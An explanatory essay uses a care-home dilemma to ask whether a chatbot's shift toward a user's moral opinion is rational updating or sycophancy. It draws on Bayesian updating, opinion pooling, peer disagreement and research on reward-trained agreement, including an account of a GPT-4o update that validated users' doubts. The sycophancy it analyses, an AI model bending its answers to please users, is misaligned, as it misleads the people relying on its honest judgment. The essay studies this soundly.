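# Shifting toward a user's moral view: rational updating on testimony or sycophancy?

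## What is in question when a chatbot comes round to a user's moral view?

Chatbots sometimes change their moral advice after the user states an opinion. Critics call this sycophancy, a machine counterpart of flattery. But people also revise their moral views when they learn that someone disagrees, and few would say this is always wrong. Whether a chatbot's change is sycophancy or a reasonable response to evidence depends on why its answer moved toward the user's view, and how far.

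Suppose a user whose parent has dementia promised years ago never to put the parent in a care home. Looking after the parent at home has become very hard, and the user asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move the parent into one. The chatbot leans toward "permissible". It says that the promise counts for something, but that the user made it without knowing what the illness would require. The user replies only, "I think it would be wrong." In its next answer, the chatbot gives the promise more weight and moves some way toward "wrong".

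Many people bring such questions to a chatbot. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found that in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives, often in the form "Should I…?".

### Four explanations of the shift

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text includes everything the user has typed, so the sentence "I think it would be wrong" can change the probabilities of everything that follows. Some shift in the chatbot's answers is therefore not very surprising. The transcript doesn't show why the shift happened, and there are at least four possible explanations.

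The user may have supplied a new argument or a new fact. Neither appears in the case as told, but a small addition would change that. Suppose the message had also said, "My sister has just offered to move in with us." The user might then be able to keep the promise, and a good answer would take the offer into account. Or suppose the user had argued that a promise meant for hard times is worth nothing if hard times cancel it. Anyone can assess that argument, so its force doesn't depend on who makes it. The chatbot would have to take the user's word about the sister's offer, but any adviser would normally accept a plain fact like that about the user's family.

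Without the sister and the argument, the user has given a bare opinion, a view stated with no argument and no new facts. A model might still treat it as evidence, because the user knows the parent, has lived with the promise for years, and may have noticed something that the first answer left out. If the answer shifted for that reason, the shift concerns the moral question itself and should apply to anyone else in the same position. One would also expect a similar shift if the user had reported the same opinion from a friend who knew the family as well and had equally good judgment.

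Only this explanation raises the question of moral testimony, meaning someone's word that an act is right or wrong, offered as a ground for believing it. A chatbot can assess an argument without trusting the person who gave it, but a bare opinion is supported only by the user's word. It therefore matters how good a judge the user is, and whether one should accept a moral view on someone's word at all.

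The model may instead take the sentence as information about the user. Someone who says "I think it would be wrong" has revealed that promises weigh heavily with them and that they may regret the move for a long time. Good advice takes account of this, perhaps by suggesting a few months of live-in care first. This changes the answer to "what should I do?" but need not change the answer to "is it wrong?" If the user then asked about a neighbour with the same promise and the same illness in the family, the model should return to its original leaning toward "permissible". The user doesn't have to be right about ethics for their statement to be informative in this way, because people are normally the best source on what they care about. This distinction is less clear if acting against one's own conscience is itself a kind of wrong, since the verdict then depends partly on the user's conviction.

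The last possibility is accommodation, in which the answer changes to suit the user and not because of any evidence. In a single transcript this can look exactly like an update on a bare opinion, because both follow the user in either direction. If the user had said "I think it's fine", either one would have strengthened the leaning toward "permissible". Telling them apart requires comparing cases. Accommodation should weaken when the user will never see the answer, whereas the evidence in an opinion stays the same whoever reads the reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, rely on this contrast to distinguish the user as the source of a claim from the user as the audience for the response.

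One shift can have several of these causes at once. The user's sentence can easily lead to such a mix, because people seldom separate what they believe about right and wrong from what they care about.

### How training can reward agreement

Accommodation can arise without a motive, from the way developers train chatbots. A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large collection, then usually trains it on examples of good answers, and then on ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly with it. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with the person asking, the adjustment will strengthen agreement whether or not the person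 is right.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for that tendency in data that Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

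A further test compared possible replies to misconceptions that a user might state. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The endorsement usually lost to a correction with an explanation, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Those models are long out of date, and the evidence was mixed even then. Some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning began, and selecting answers by their preference-model scores reduced certain forms of it. The mechanism has appeared conspicuously at least once since. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the update made the model validate users' doubts and fuel their anger, and that the company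 began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the changes weakened its primary reward signal.

Most specialists accept this kind of explanation. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues found that 88.7% of 106 experts agreed that RLHF or other preference learning is the main cause of sycophancy. This result measures opinion, and Shapira and colleagues disagree. They think the usual account overstates the role of approval, and that models give too much weight to claims in a conversation more generally.

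The misconceptions used to test Claude 2's preference model had known corrections, so the test could show where accuracy was lost to agreement. Nobody can check a rater's choice between two answers about the care home in this way. The rater can reward the answer that seems better reasoned, but may easily reward the more agreeable one without noticing. The training history is therefore a reason to suspect accommodation when an answer moves toward the user's view on a moral question, but it does not establish the cause of any particular shift.

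### In what sense a model has a credence

We can measure how far an answer has moved by the change in the chatbot's credence, its degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot in the care-home case puts the probability that the move is permissible at 0.7 before the user's remark and at 0.55 after it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses numbers of this sort. It calls them the model's "beliefs", but uses the word only for the probability estimates that the model gives on request and assumes nothing about inner states.

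Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, infer a model's leaning from its answers instead. One of their questions, which is close to the care-home case, asks whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. The model answers with a digit from 1 to 7, and Wang and Koch record the probability it assigns to each digit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not expose these probabilities, so they ask it the question twenty times and count the answers.

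Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most likely digit a probability of about 0.98, but across the dilemmas those digits were spread evenly over the whole scale, including the neutral middle. A model that is almost sure to output "4" is consistently neutral, so the 0.98 doesn't measure confidence that an act is right or wrong. For the care-home question, the more direct measure is the model's stated probability that the move is permissible, if it gives a sensible one.

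It is less clear whether models have anything that should be called confidence. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, experimental techniques may not measure them reliably. The limited sense of confidence is still very useful for judging a shift. If the stated probability drops from 0.7 to 0.55 after a bare opinion, one can ask whether the opinion justified a drop of that size, and the answer does not depend on what the model is like inside.

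### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or validating a user more than the evidence or reasons warrant. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), the broad definition in the field is unwarranted agreement, but researchers have measured sycophancy in very different ways.

On this definition, sycophancy is agreeing with the user more than the evidence warrants, while accommodation is shifting an answer in order to please the user. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model that overrates every claim in a conversation will agree too much with its user even if it has no tendency to please. A model that shifts its answer to please the user might land on 0.55 when properly weighing the evidence would have led to the same figure. That answer isn't sycophantic, though there is little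 reason to trust the process that produced it.

Researchers also use "sycophancy" more broadly than this. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found the word applied to endorsing false claims, overpraising the user and holding back criticism. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, introduced "social sycophancy" for the excessive protection of a user's desired self-image. These differences in definition affect results. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in one test of whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% of the experts called sycophancy a significant problem, but individual experts agreed little on how sycophantic a given behaviour is (0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

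The care-home shift falls into a class of output that Ye and colleagues describe as adopting or validating a user's opinion or moral stance. Of the 70 papers, 30 deal with this class. The description doesn't include whether the model had good grounds for adopting the stance. The experts rated "shifts to match user's stance on interpersonal conflicts" 1.34 on average on a scale from −3 to +3, which is on the sycophantic side but well below the maximum. They had to rate it without knowing why the model shifted, which may explain some of their disagreement.

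Company definitions leave a similar gap. Anthropic defines sycophancy as excessive agreement, and its automatic classifier looked, among other things, at whether Claude held its position when challenged. It flagged sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships, and 18% of those where the user pushed back. A model that changed its answer for a good reason might do badly on that criterion. OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines, which Ye and colleagues quote, come closer to the distinction by stating that the assistant "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". The word "solely" rules out mere accommodation but allows a change made for another reason.

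### Is the user's opinion evidence at all?

Researchers disagree about whether a bare opinion is such a ground. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, list the user's preferred moral view and the order of considerations among the features that should not affect a verdict. On their account, a model should change its answer because of the sister's offer but not because the user says "I think it would be wrong". Atwell and colleagues assume instead that a rational agent treats a user's opinion as evidence, and they look for sycophancy in shifts that go beyond a rational update. Wang and Koch likewise object to tests that count every change from a model's first answer as capitulation. Sharma and colleagues had conceded that how far models should update on their users' opinions is "a nuanced question", but did not discuss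 it further.

One reason for a chatbot to ignore a user's moral opinion is that two users might describe the same parent, the same illness and the same promise, and get opposite verdicts because one had said "wrong" and the other "fine". The model would then seem to be choosing its arguments to fit the conclusion each user preferred. Those who count opinions as evidence can reply that the two conversations contain different evidence, so the model's credences should differ somewhat. That reply defends a small difference in credence better than it defends opposite verdicts.

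Part of the disagreement comes from confusing what makes an act wrong with what indicates that it is wrong. Leaving aside the complication about conscience, the user's opinion does not make the move to the care home wrong, and in that sense it is irrelevant. It could still be evidence that the move is wrong, since evidence seldom makes true the thing it supports. A pharmacist's assurance does not make two drugs safe to take together, but a patient still has good reason to rely on it. It is harder to say whether an ordinary user's unexplained moral opinion is evidence in the same way. That depends on whether people say "I think it would be wrong" more often when the act is wrong than when it is not, and on whether a model whose training text already contains a vast amount of human moral opinion can learn anything from one more.

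## How far should a stated opinion move a rational agent?

The strength of a bare opinion as evidence depends on how much more often people say "I think it would be wrong" about wrong acts than about permissible ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence on new evidence, gives how far a rational agent's credence should shift.

### The likelihood ratio of an opinion

The arithmetic is simplest in odds. The chatbot in the care-home case starts with a credence of 0.7 that the act is permissible. That leaves 0.3 for "wrong", so the odds of "wrong" are 3 to 7. Bayes' rule then takes a single multiplication:

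*odds of "wrong" after the opinion = odds of "wrong" before it × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability that this user would say "wrong" if the act is wrong, divided by the probability that they would say it if the act is permissible. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the act is wrong, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The ratio can fall below 1 because some people's opinions are a reason to believe the opposite. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call such people anti-experts and give certain film critics as an example.

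Suppose the user judges questions like this one correctly 60% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. The odds of "wrong" go from 3 to 7 up to 4.5 to 7, and the credence in "permissible" falls to about 0.61. Other users would call for other shifts:

| The user | Likelihood ratio | Credence in "permissible" after "I think it would be wrong" |
|---|---|---|
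| is right 60% of the time | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| is right 70% of the time | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| is right 90% of the time | 9 | 0.21 |
| says "wrong" whatever the truth | 1 | 0.70 |

The opinion of a user who is right 70% of the time exactly cancels the model's initial lean. If the user is right 90% of the time, the model should shift to the view that the act is probably wrong, even if the user gives no reasons. The user in the last row might be someone who condemns every broken promise. That person may be sincere, but their opinion is no evidence about this promise because they would have condemned it regardless. The earlier example of a drop from 0.7 to 0.55 would be appropriate for a user who is right about 66% of the time.

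The same opinion shifts a model's credence by different amounts depending on where the credence starts. Disagreement from a user who is right 60% of the time lowers a credence of 0.5 to 0.4, but a credence of 0.95 only to about 0.93. A model that shifts only slightly may therefore be giving the user's opinion full weight but have been nearly sure already.

"Right 60% of the time" is also ambiguous. As Easwaran and colleagues point out, a witness's reliability can mean how often the witness reports a thing when it is true, or how often the thing is true when the witness reports it. The table uses the first meaning. Under the second, 60% of the acts this user condemns in such circumstances are wrong, and the model should set its probability for "permissible" directly to 0.4, because that figure already accounts for how common wrong acts are.

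People's errors can also be lopsided. A scrupulous person's reassurance, for example, is much stronger evidence than their disapproval. Suppose a scrupulous user says "wrong" about 90% of wrong acts but also about 60% of permissible ones. The likelihood ratio of "wrong" from this user is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 again, so the model should again move to 0.61. If the same user says "I think it's fine", the ratio in favour of "permissible" is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and the model should go up to about 0.90.

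### What the possible shifts must average to

Before the user answers, the model can work out where each answer would take it. With the 60% user, "wrong" leads to 0.61 and "fine" leads to 0.78. The model can also work out how likely each answer is. It should expect "wrong" with probability 0.46 (0.3 × 0.6 for a correct condemnation plus 0.7 × 0.4 for a mistaken one) and "fine" with probability 0.54. Weighting each later credence by its probability gives

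0.46 × 0.61 + 0.54 × 0.78 = 0.70,

which is the credence the model started with.

This holds for any evidence. The starting 0.7 is the sum of 0.28, the probability that the act is permissible and the user says "wrong", and 0.42, the probability that it is permissible and the user says "fine". Averaging the later credences adds the same two numbers. A model that expected its credence to fall on average after the user spoke would already have a reason to lower it.

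Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with people who broke it. Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described in 1631 how accusers treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of witchcraft, the latter on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. If both findings raise the probability of guilt, the accusers should have raised it before looking. The rule does allow a likely small shift in one direction to balance an unlikely large shift in the other. With the scrupulous user, for example, the model should expect to hear "wrong" 69% of the time, which would lower its credence to 0.61, and "fine" 31% of the time, which would raise it to 0.90.

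A chatbot that would move toward "wrong" if the user said "wrong", and toward "permissible" if the user said "fine", is doing what the constraint requires of anyone who treats the answer as evidence. Following the user in both directions is therefore not irrational in itself, though the size of the shifts may be. With the 60% user, the model's probability for "permissible" should be 0.61 after "wrong" and 0.78 after "fine", so it should still favor "permissible" in both cases.

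Now suppose the model treats this user as right 90% of the time. Its credence will move from 0.7 to either 0.21 or 0.95. If 0.7 was a fair starting estimate and the user is really right 60% of the time, the resulting credences average about 0.61. Giving users too much weight pulls credences toward the middle on average, because strong leanings are reversed too easily. The model's own figures would not reveal this error. Under the 90% assumption, the user should say "wrong" only 34% of the time, and at that rate the later credences would average 0.7. To find the error, someone has to compare that predicted rate with how often users actually say "wrong".

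*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this constraint into a test for language models. Over many questions, it compares the credence a model expresses at the start of its reasoning with its credence at the end, and fits a straight line that predicts the change from the starting credence. The slope should be zero for a reasoner that obeys Bayes' rule. A positive slope means that high credences tend to go higher and low ones lower, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. A negative slope means over-reaction, which a model would show if it overrated its users.

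The questions included forecasts, decisions on academic papers, and contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post strongly held views and invite counterarguments. Entrenchment was widespread across the models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, and where the right answer was known, more entrenchment was associated with less accuracy. So these models broke the constraint by favoring their initial views too much rather than by yielding too easily. But the shifts came from a model's own reasoning or a debate with a copy of itself, and the same models might well behave differently when a user pushes back.

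A negative slope also calls for caution. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the same test on AI agents and warns that noisy measurements can make a perfectly rational agent appear to over-react. If the first reading of a credence is too high by chance, the second will usually be lower, even when the credence has not changed.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) proves that a shift from a starting credence to a set of possible later ones can be represented as a response to evidence if and only if the credences together satisfy a general form of the reflection principle. Under the familiar form of that principle, people should treat their own future credences as they would an expert's. The theorem does not establish what actually caused the shift. A chatbot that moved to 0.61 or 0.78 purely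 to please its users would satisfy the averaging constraint just as well as one that had weighed their opinions.

### Averaging credences or multiplying odds

So far the user has said only "wrong" or "fine", but people often also indicate how sure they are. Suppose the model initially gives "permissible" a probability of 0.8, and the user says they are about 70% sure it would be wrong, which implies a probability of 0.3 for "permissible". Two simple rules for combining these probabilities give different answers. Averaging them gives 0.55. Multiplying the odds (4 to 1 for the model, 3 to 7 for the user) gives 12 to 7, or about 0.63.

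Easwaran and colleagues defend multiplication as a shortcut for people who cannot carry out the full Bayesian calculation. It matches Bayes' rule exactly if the user's likelihoods have a certain simple form. For example, if the user rounds their credence that the act is permissible to the nearest tenth, multiplication is exact when they report 0.3 with probability 3/55 if the act is permissible and 7/55 if it is wrong, 0.4 with probability 4/55 or 6/55, and so on up the scale. A report of 0.3 then has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, the same as for the user in the table who is right 70% of the time. Multiplication therefore treats a person who is 70% sure as a source that is right 70% of the time, which gives too much weight to anyone overconfident. Raising the person's odds to a power below 1 before multiplying can correct for this, but choosing the power again requires a view about how good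 a judge the person is.

Averaging two people's credences never gives a result outside their range, which is a problem when the two roughly agree. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 0.97 confident in a dosage and an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 0.96 confident in it. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident on learning this. Multiplying their odds gives about 0.998, which is surely closer to the right response, since the two doctors are very unlikely to have made the same mistake.

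The result of averaging also depends on the order in which opinions arrive. A person at 0.3 who averages first with someone at 0.5 and then with someone at 0.8 ends at 0.6, but the opposite order gives 0.525. Multiplication gives about 0.63 both times. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) show that, under four modest conditions, multiplying is the only rule that makes the order irrelevant when a person also adjusts their other beliefs to fit each new credence. They don't claim that multiplying is always best, and one of their conditions, that swapping the two people's credences makes no difference, is reasonable only if the two are equally competent and well informed.

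The choice between the rules should depend on where the opinions came from. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that averaging has a procedural justification but not an epistemic one, because it can represent the members of a group fairly but does not in general combine their evidence properly. They recommend a geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities, takes a root and rescales the result, for people who interpret the same information differently. Multiplying without taking the root suits people who each have separate information.

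| Rule | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.8 | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.55 | 0.80 | a fair compromise within a group |
| Geometric averaging | 0.57 | 0.80 | different readings of the same information |
| Multiplying odds | 0.63 | 0.94 | separate information on each side |

If the user's siblings had to settle on a common position about the parent, averaging might be a decent way to do it. A chatbot trying to estimate whether the act is wrong has a different task, and no obvious reason to split the difference. (Whether people who regard each other as equals must give their opinions equal weight is a further dispute, and equal weight doesn't have to mean averaging, since multiplication also treats the two credences alike.)

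The care-home case doesn't fit neatly into any row. The user and the model share the facts the user typed in, and probably many common moral opinions about promises and illness, but the user also knows things about the parent that they didn't mention. Easwaran and colleagues handle such mixtures by changing which level of confidence counts as no news. In their example, friends in Southern California all know that 80% of days there are sunny. A friend who is 0.8 confident of sun on Saturday tells the others nothing new, but one who is only 0.7 confident gives them evidence against sun.

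The correction can reverse the direction of a shift. Suppose the background information shared by the model and the user supports a credence of 0.7 in "permissible". The model has no other information, and the user's credence is 0.6. Plain multiplication raises the model's credence to 0.78, because the user's is above 0.5. But the user started from the same 0.7 and moved down, presumably because of something they know about the parent. With the correction, the model should move to 0.6, the user's own credence. This is the right response to someone who has all of the model's information and more, as long as they have reasoned well about it.

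Multiplying two people's odds can also overshoot when they are judging the strength of the same evidence. Suppose both know that a coin is either fair or lands heads two times in three, and each is 0.6 confident of heads on the next toss. Multiplying their odds of heads gives 0.69, although both know that the chance cannot exceed 0.67. Easwaran and colleagues recommend combining their opinions about which coin it is and then calculating the chance of heads, which is about 0.63. They suggest similar treatment for two forecasters who read the same weather data differently. A moral disagreement over agreed facts seems closer to the forecasters' case than to that of two witnesses who saw different things. If so, a model and a user who lean the same way shouldn't become nearly certain just because they agree.

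Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single pooling rule works for every occasion. For a model facing one user, the rules are best treated as approximations to the likelihood ratio, useful when their assumptions roughly hold.

### Repeated and copied opinions

Users often repeat themselves. If the 60% user says "I think it would be wrong" three times, and the model multiplies its odds for "wrong" by 1.5 each time, its credence in "permissible" goes from 0.7 to 0.61, then 0.51, then 0.41. The model has changed sides, though it has received no new evidence since the first message. Using the same likelihood ratio again is a mistake because, once the user has stated the opinion, they are about equally likely to repeat it whether or not it is true, so the ratio for the repetition is close to 1. If the user has thought seriously about the model's reasons in the meantime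 and still disagrees, that is some new evidence, though probably much less than the original opinion was.

Opinions from several people raise the same problem. Suppose the user adds that two siblings also think it would be wrong, and each of the three is right 60% of the time. If they reached their views separately, the model should update three times and end at 0.41. If the siblings are only repeating the user's view, their agreement adds nothing and the model should stay at 0.61. In most families the views are presumably partly independent, so the answer lies between these figures.

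Easwaran and colleagues work through a case where the copying is harder to see. Someone with a credence of 0.8 hears from two people who each started at 0.6. If all three formed their opinions independently, multiplying the odds takes the first person to 0.9. But suppose the other two had already talked, and each had moved to 0.69 on learning the other's opinion. Multiplying by both of the new figures counts each original opinion twice and gives about 0.95, as if four people at 0.6 had spoken. Giving each of the two a weight of one half restores the answer of 0.9, but that correction requires knowing that they had talked.

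When opinions are independent, their combined force grows quickly with their number. By the same arithmetic, if ten jurors who are each right 80% of the time all agree, their verdict is as likely to be right as one reached by 1,010 such jurors against 1,000. People tend to find this hard to believe, and for actual crowds they are often right to doubt it, because large groups rarely form their opinions separately. Partial dependence is harder to handle than outright copying. One could give each of five partly dependent people a weight of three fifths, so that they count as three, but Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula works in general.

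### Where a figure for moral reliability could come from

All these calculations start from an assumed reliability, and their results depend almost entirely on it. In the care-home case, raising that figure from 50% to 90% lowers the model's answer from 0.7 to 0.21.

There may be no such number for a person one has just met. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of being introduced to a professor from a distant university, when nobody has prior expectations about what that particular stranger will think. A chatbot is in this position with most of its users. Easwaran and colleagues' shortcut doesn't require stating the likelihoods, but it still assumes that the stranger is more confident of true claims than of false ones.

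However, the model doesn't need to know exactly how reliable this user is. If it thinks the user is equally likely to be right half the time or 70% of the time, a single opinion has the same effect as one from a user who is right 60% of the time. For one opinion, the average reliability of people in the user's position is enough, provided someone can estimate it.

For many subjects, a track record can show how likely someone is to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to mathematics problems. In their past disagreements, Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and neither 20%. When they next disagree, Danny has good reason to think Janice is as likely to be right as he is. They could compile this record because someone could check the answers.

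Moral questions have no set of answers that all sides accept as correct. If the model scores a user's past moral opinions against its own, it measures how often the user agrees with it, and it will rate users who disagree as unreliable whether or not they are. The calculation also assumes that moral opinions can be correct or incorrect. If "it would be wrong" only expressed a taste, it would be meaningless to say that a user is right 60% of the time.

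Without a record, one can look for indirect signs of reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors that affect how likely a person is to answer a question correctly, including their evidence, the time they have spent on it, their attentiveness and their biases. The care-home user has good evidence and has spent time on the question, but may be exhausted or burdened by guilt, and it is far from clear how to turn these factors into a percentage. One could also test people on moral questions that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether it is wrong to torment an animal for fun. But nearly everyone would pass, and someone with a perfect score might still be unreliable about a promise concerning a care home, on which thoughtful people disagree.

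## Must people who disagree as equals give ground?

We may not know how often someone is right about moral questions, but still judge that they are about as good at answering them as we are. Philosophers call someone we judge to be our equal in this way an epistemic peer, and they disagree about what to do when a peer reaches a different conclusion. Conciliationists hold that we must move some way toward the peer's opinion, while defenders of the steadfast view hold that we may sometimes keep our confidence unchanged. Both sides mostly use examples from arithmetic, horse racing and weather forecasting, where it is easier to tell who is a peer. Moral disputes are harder, and some philosophers who would move toward a peer's answer when splitting a restaurant bill have reasons for not doing so when the dispute is about abortion.

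### A restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who split a restaurant bill evenly after adding a 20% tip. One of them works out in their head that each share comes to $43. Another gets $45. The two have done this at many dinners, and when their answers differed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is unusually tired tonight or has had more wine. Christensen thinks that the person who got $43 should now be roughly as confident in $45 as in $43. (Giving ground does not mean settling on $44, which neither of them has any reason to believe.)

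Suppose that before doing the sum, the two had asked which of them would more likely be wrong if they disagreed. They would have said that both were equally likely to be. They then disagree, and the person who got $43 has a convincing calculation in mind. But that person already knew that if they disagreed, both of them would have one, so having it gives them no new reason to favor their own answer.

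Christensen uses an example of two doctors to argue that peers should move about halfway toward each other's view. One doctor gives diagnosis A a probability of 65% and diagnosis B 35%, while a colleague who has studied the same records gives A 35% and B 65%. If the first doctor knows from experience that the colleague is slightly more reliable, the first doctor should treat the patient for B, which means moving more than halfway. It would be strange if the first doctor could stop well short of halfway when the colleague was exactly as reliable.

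### The equal weight view

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the conciliationist position an exact form, the equal weight view. After learning that an adviser disagrees, one should set

*credence that one is right = prior probability that one would be right, given a disagreement in these circumstances*

"Prior" here means setting aside one's own reasoning about the disputed question and whatever one knows of the adviser's reasoning. It need not mean earlier in time, since people often settle a question years before they meet someone who disagrees. The circumstances include how much coffee each person has drunk, how sure each felt, and how absurd each finds the other's answer. They exclude the detailed steps of the reasoning, because judging those would mean thinking the question through again.

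Elga counts someone as a peer if this prior probability is one half, but the rule also covers other advisers. If a friend cannot think straight in hot weather, and you expected to be right in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, you should be 80% confident that you are right when one occurs.

Elga defends the rule by describing a case in which someone breaks it. Suppose two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements that person would expect to have been right in about 70, and would conclude that they were the better judge. Elga finds this absurd even if the person really has judged the races better, because they have only compared their friend's answers with their own, which gives them no evidence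 of who judged better.

### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

The diner who got $43 might say that the other diner made a mistake because she got $45 and the shares are $43. This argument begs the question, because it uses the disputed answer to discredit the person who disputes it. Conciliationists therefore require independence: each person must judge the other's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning. The two camps divide mainly over this principle, as Christensen argues in *Disagreement as Evidence* (2009).

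Some cases seem to count against it. If the friend had said that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, one could surely dismiss the answer, and the obvious reason is that $450 can't be right. Christensen thinks the real reason is that the friend has evidently not checked the answer against the total, which is a far more reliable method than mental arithmetic. This reason concerns the reliability of each person's method, and it would hold whoever had done the sum.

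Being very sure is not enough by itself to justify holding firm when an equal disagrees. Suppose a friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and the ticket's entry number is the sum of three six-digit numbers printed on it. You add them up, find that the total doesn't match the winning number, and are more than 99.9999% sure that the ticket has lost. Then your friend adds them up and says it has won. Your confidence should fall a long way, because either of you could easily have made a mistake in the addition.

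Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view gives more weight to how well justified a belief was before the disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lackey agrees with Christensen about the $43 and the $45, but she sees no need to become less confident when a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4. Her belief was so well justified that the denial gives her reason to think something is wrong with the colleague. She can blame him rather than herself because she has personal information, meaning she can tell that she is alert and sincere much better than she can tell whether he is.

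Christensen accepts much of this but denies that it breaks independence. If two people have each checked a sum several times with a calculator and still disagree, an ordinary slip is very unlikely, so one of them is probably joking, lying or impaired. Each can rule that out more easily for themselves than for the other, and this reasoning does not depend on what the sum comes to. In the lottery case, an ordinary slip would explain the disagreement. Whether to give ground seems to depend on whether the disagreement could easily have come from the kind of mistake that competent people make. Lackey's exception would then protect the belief that tormenting animals for fun is wrong. It would give much less protection to a belief about a promise and a care home, where competent people can go wrong without being drunk or insincere.

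### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly (2005), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, starts from the fact that when two people disagree over shared evidence, one may have judged it better. Suppose the evidence supports a hypothesis. One peer judges the evidence correctly and believes the hypothesis, while the other misjudges it and rejects the hypothesis. Once they learn that they disagree, each has the original evidence plus the facts that one competent person believes the hypothesis and another rejects it. These facts are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well one has judged a question. Kelly argues that even if these facts bear on the hypothesis, they cancel each other out, and the original evidence still supports it. The person who judged correctly may therefore keep their belief, while the other should change their mind. Kelly thinks the two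 can still be peers, since chess players of equal skill do not always draw.

Kelly adds that whether anyone actually disagrees can be an accident. A tyrant who killed everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute would not make the other side's view any more reasonable. But such agreement is poor evidence, because the tyrant would have produced it whatever the truth was. Christensen replies that people already know they might have made a mistake, and a peer's actual disagreement makes it more probable that they have. If 17 expert mental calculators all got $45, an ordinary diner who remained just as confident in $43 would be irrational, even if $43 were correct.

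The claim that the two opinions cancel out also has a gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Matheson objects that people who know they are competent can already count their own opinion as higher-order evidence before the peer speaks. If the peer's opinion cancels that evidence, they have less support than before, so their confidence should drop.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly moved to a more moderate position, the total evidence view. On this view, the reasonable belief after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, and one peer has that credence while the other has 0.8. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly finds it plausible that the peer at 0.2 should move up, but not that the two should move equally far when only one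 of them has made a mistake.

In another of Kelly's examples, two peers misread evidence that supports a credence of only 0.3. One arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, and they compromise on 0.8. Multiplying their odds instead would give about 0.95. If they went through their evidence together, they would find only the weak evidence that each already had. Kelly doubts that meeting each other could have made their confidence reasonable.

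Christensen answers that conciliationism only concerns the right response to one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion. People can respond to that properly and still hold an unreasonable belief because of an earlier mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel example. Jack hears a bump in the night, irrationally concludes that there is an intruder, and finds nobody upstairs. He can then reasonably infer that the intruder is downstairs, though he should not have believed there was one.

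So Kelly is probably right about what all the evidence together supports. But people who disagree will struggle to apply the total evidence view, because each thinks they are the one who read the evidence correctly. They can apply the equal weight view without knowing who read the evidence correctly.

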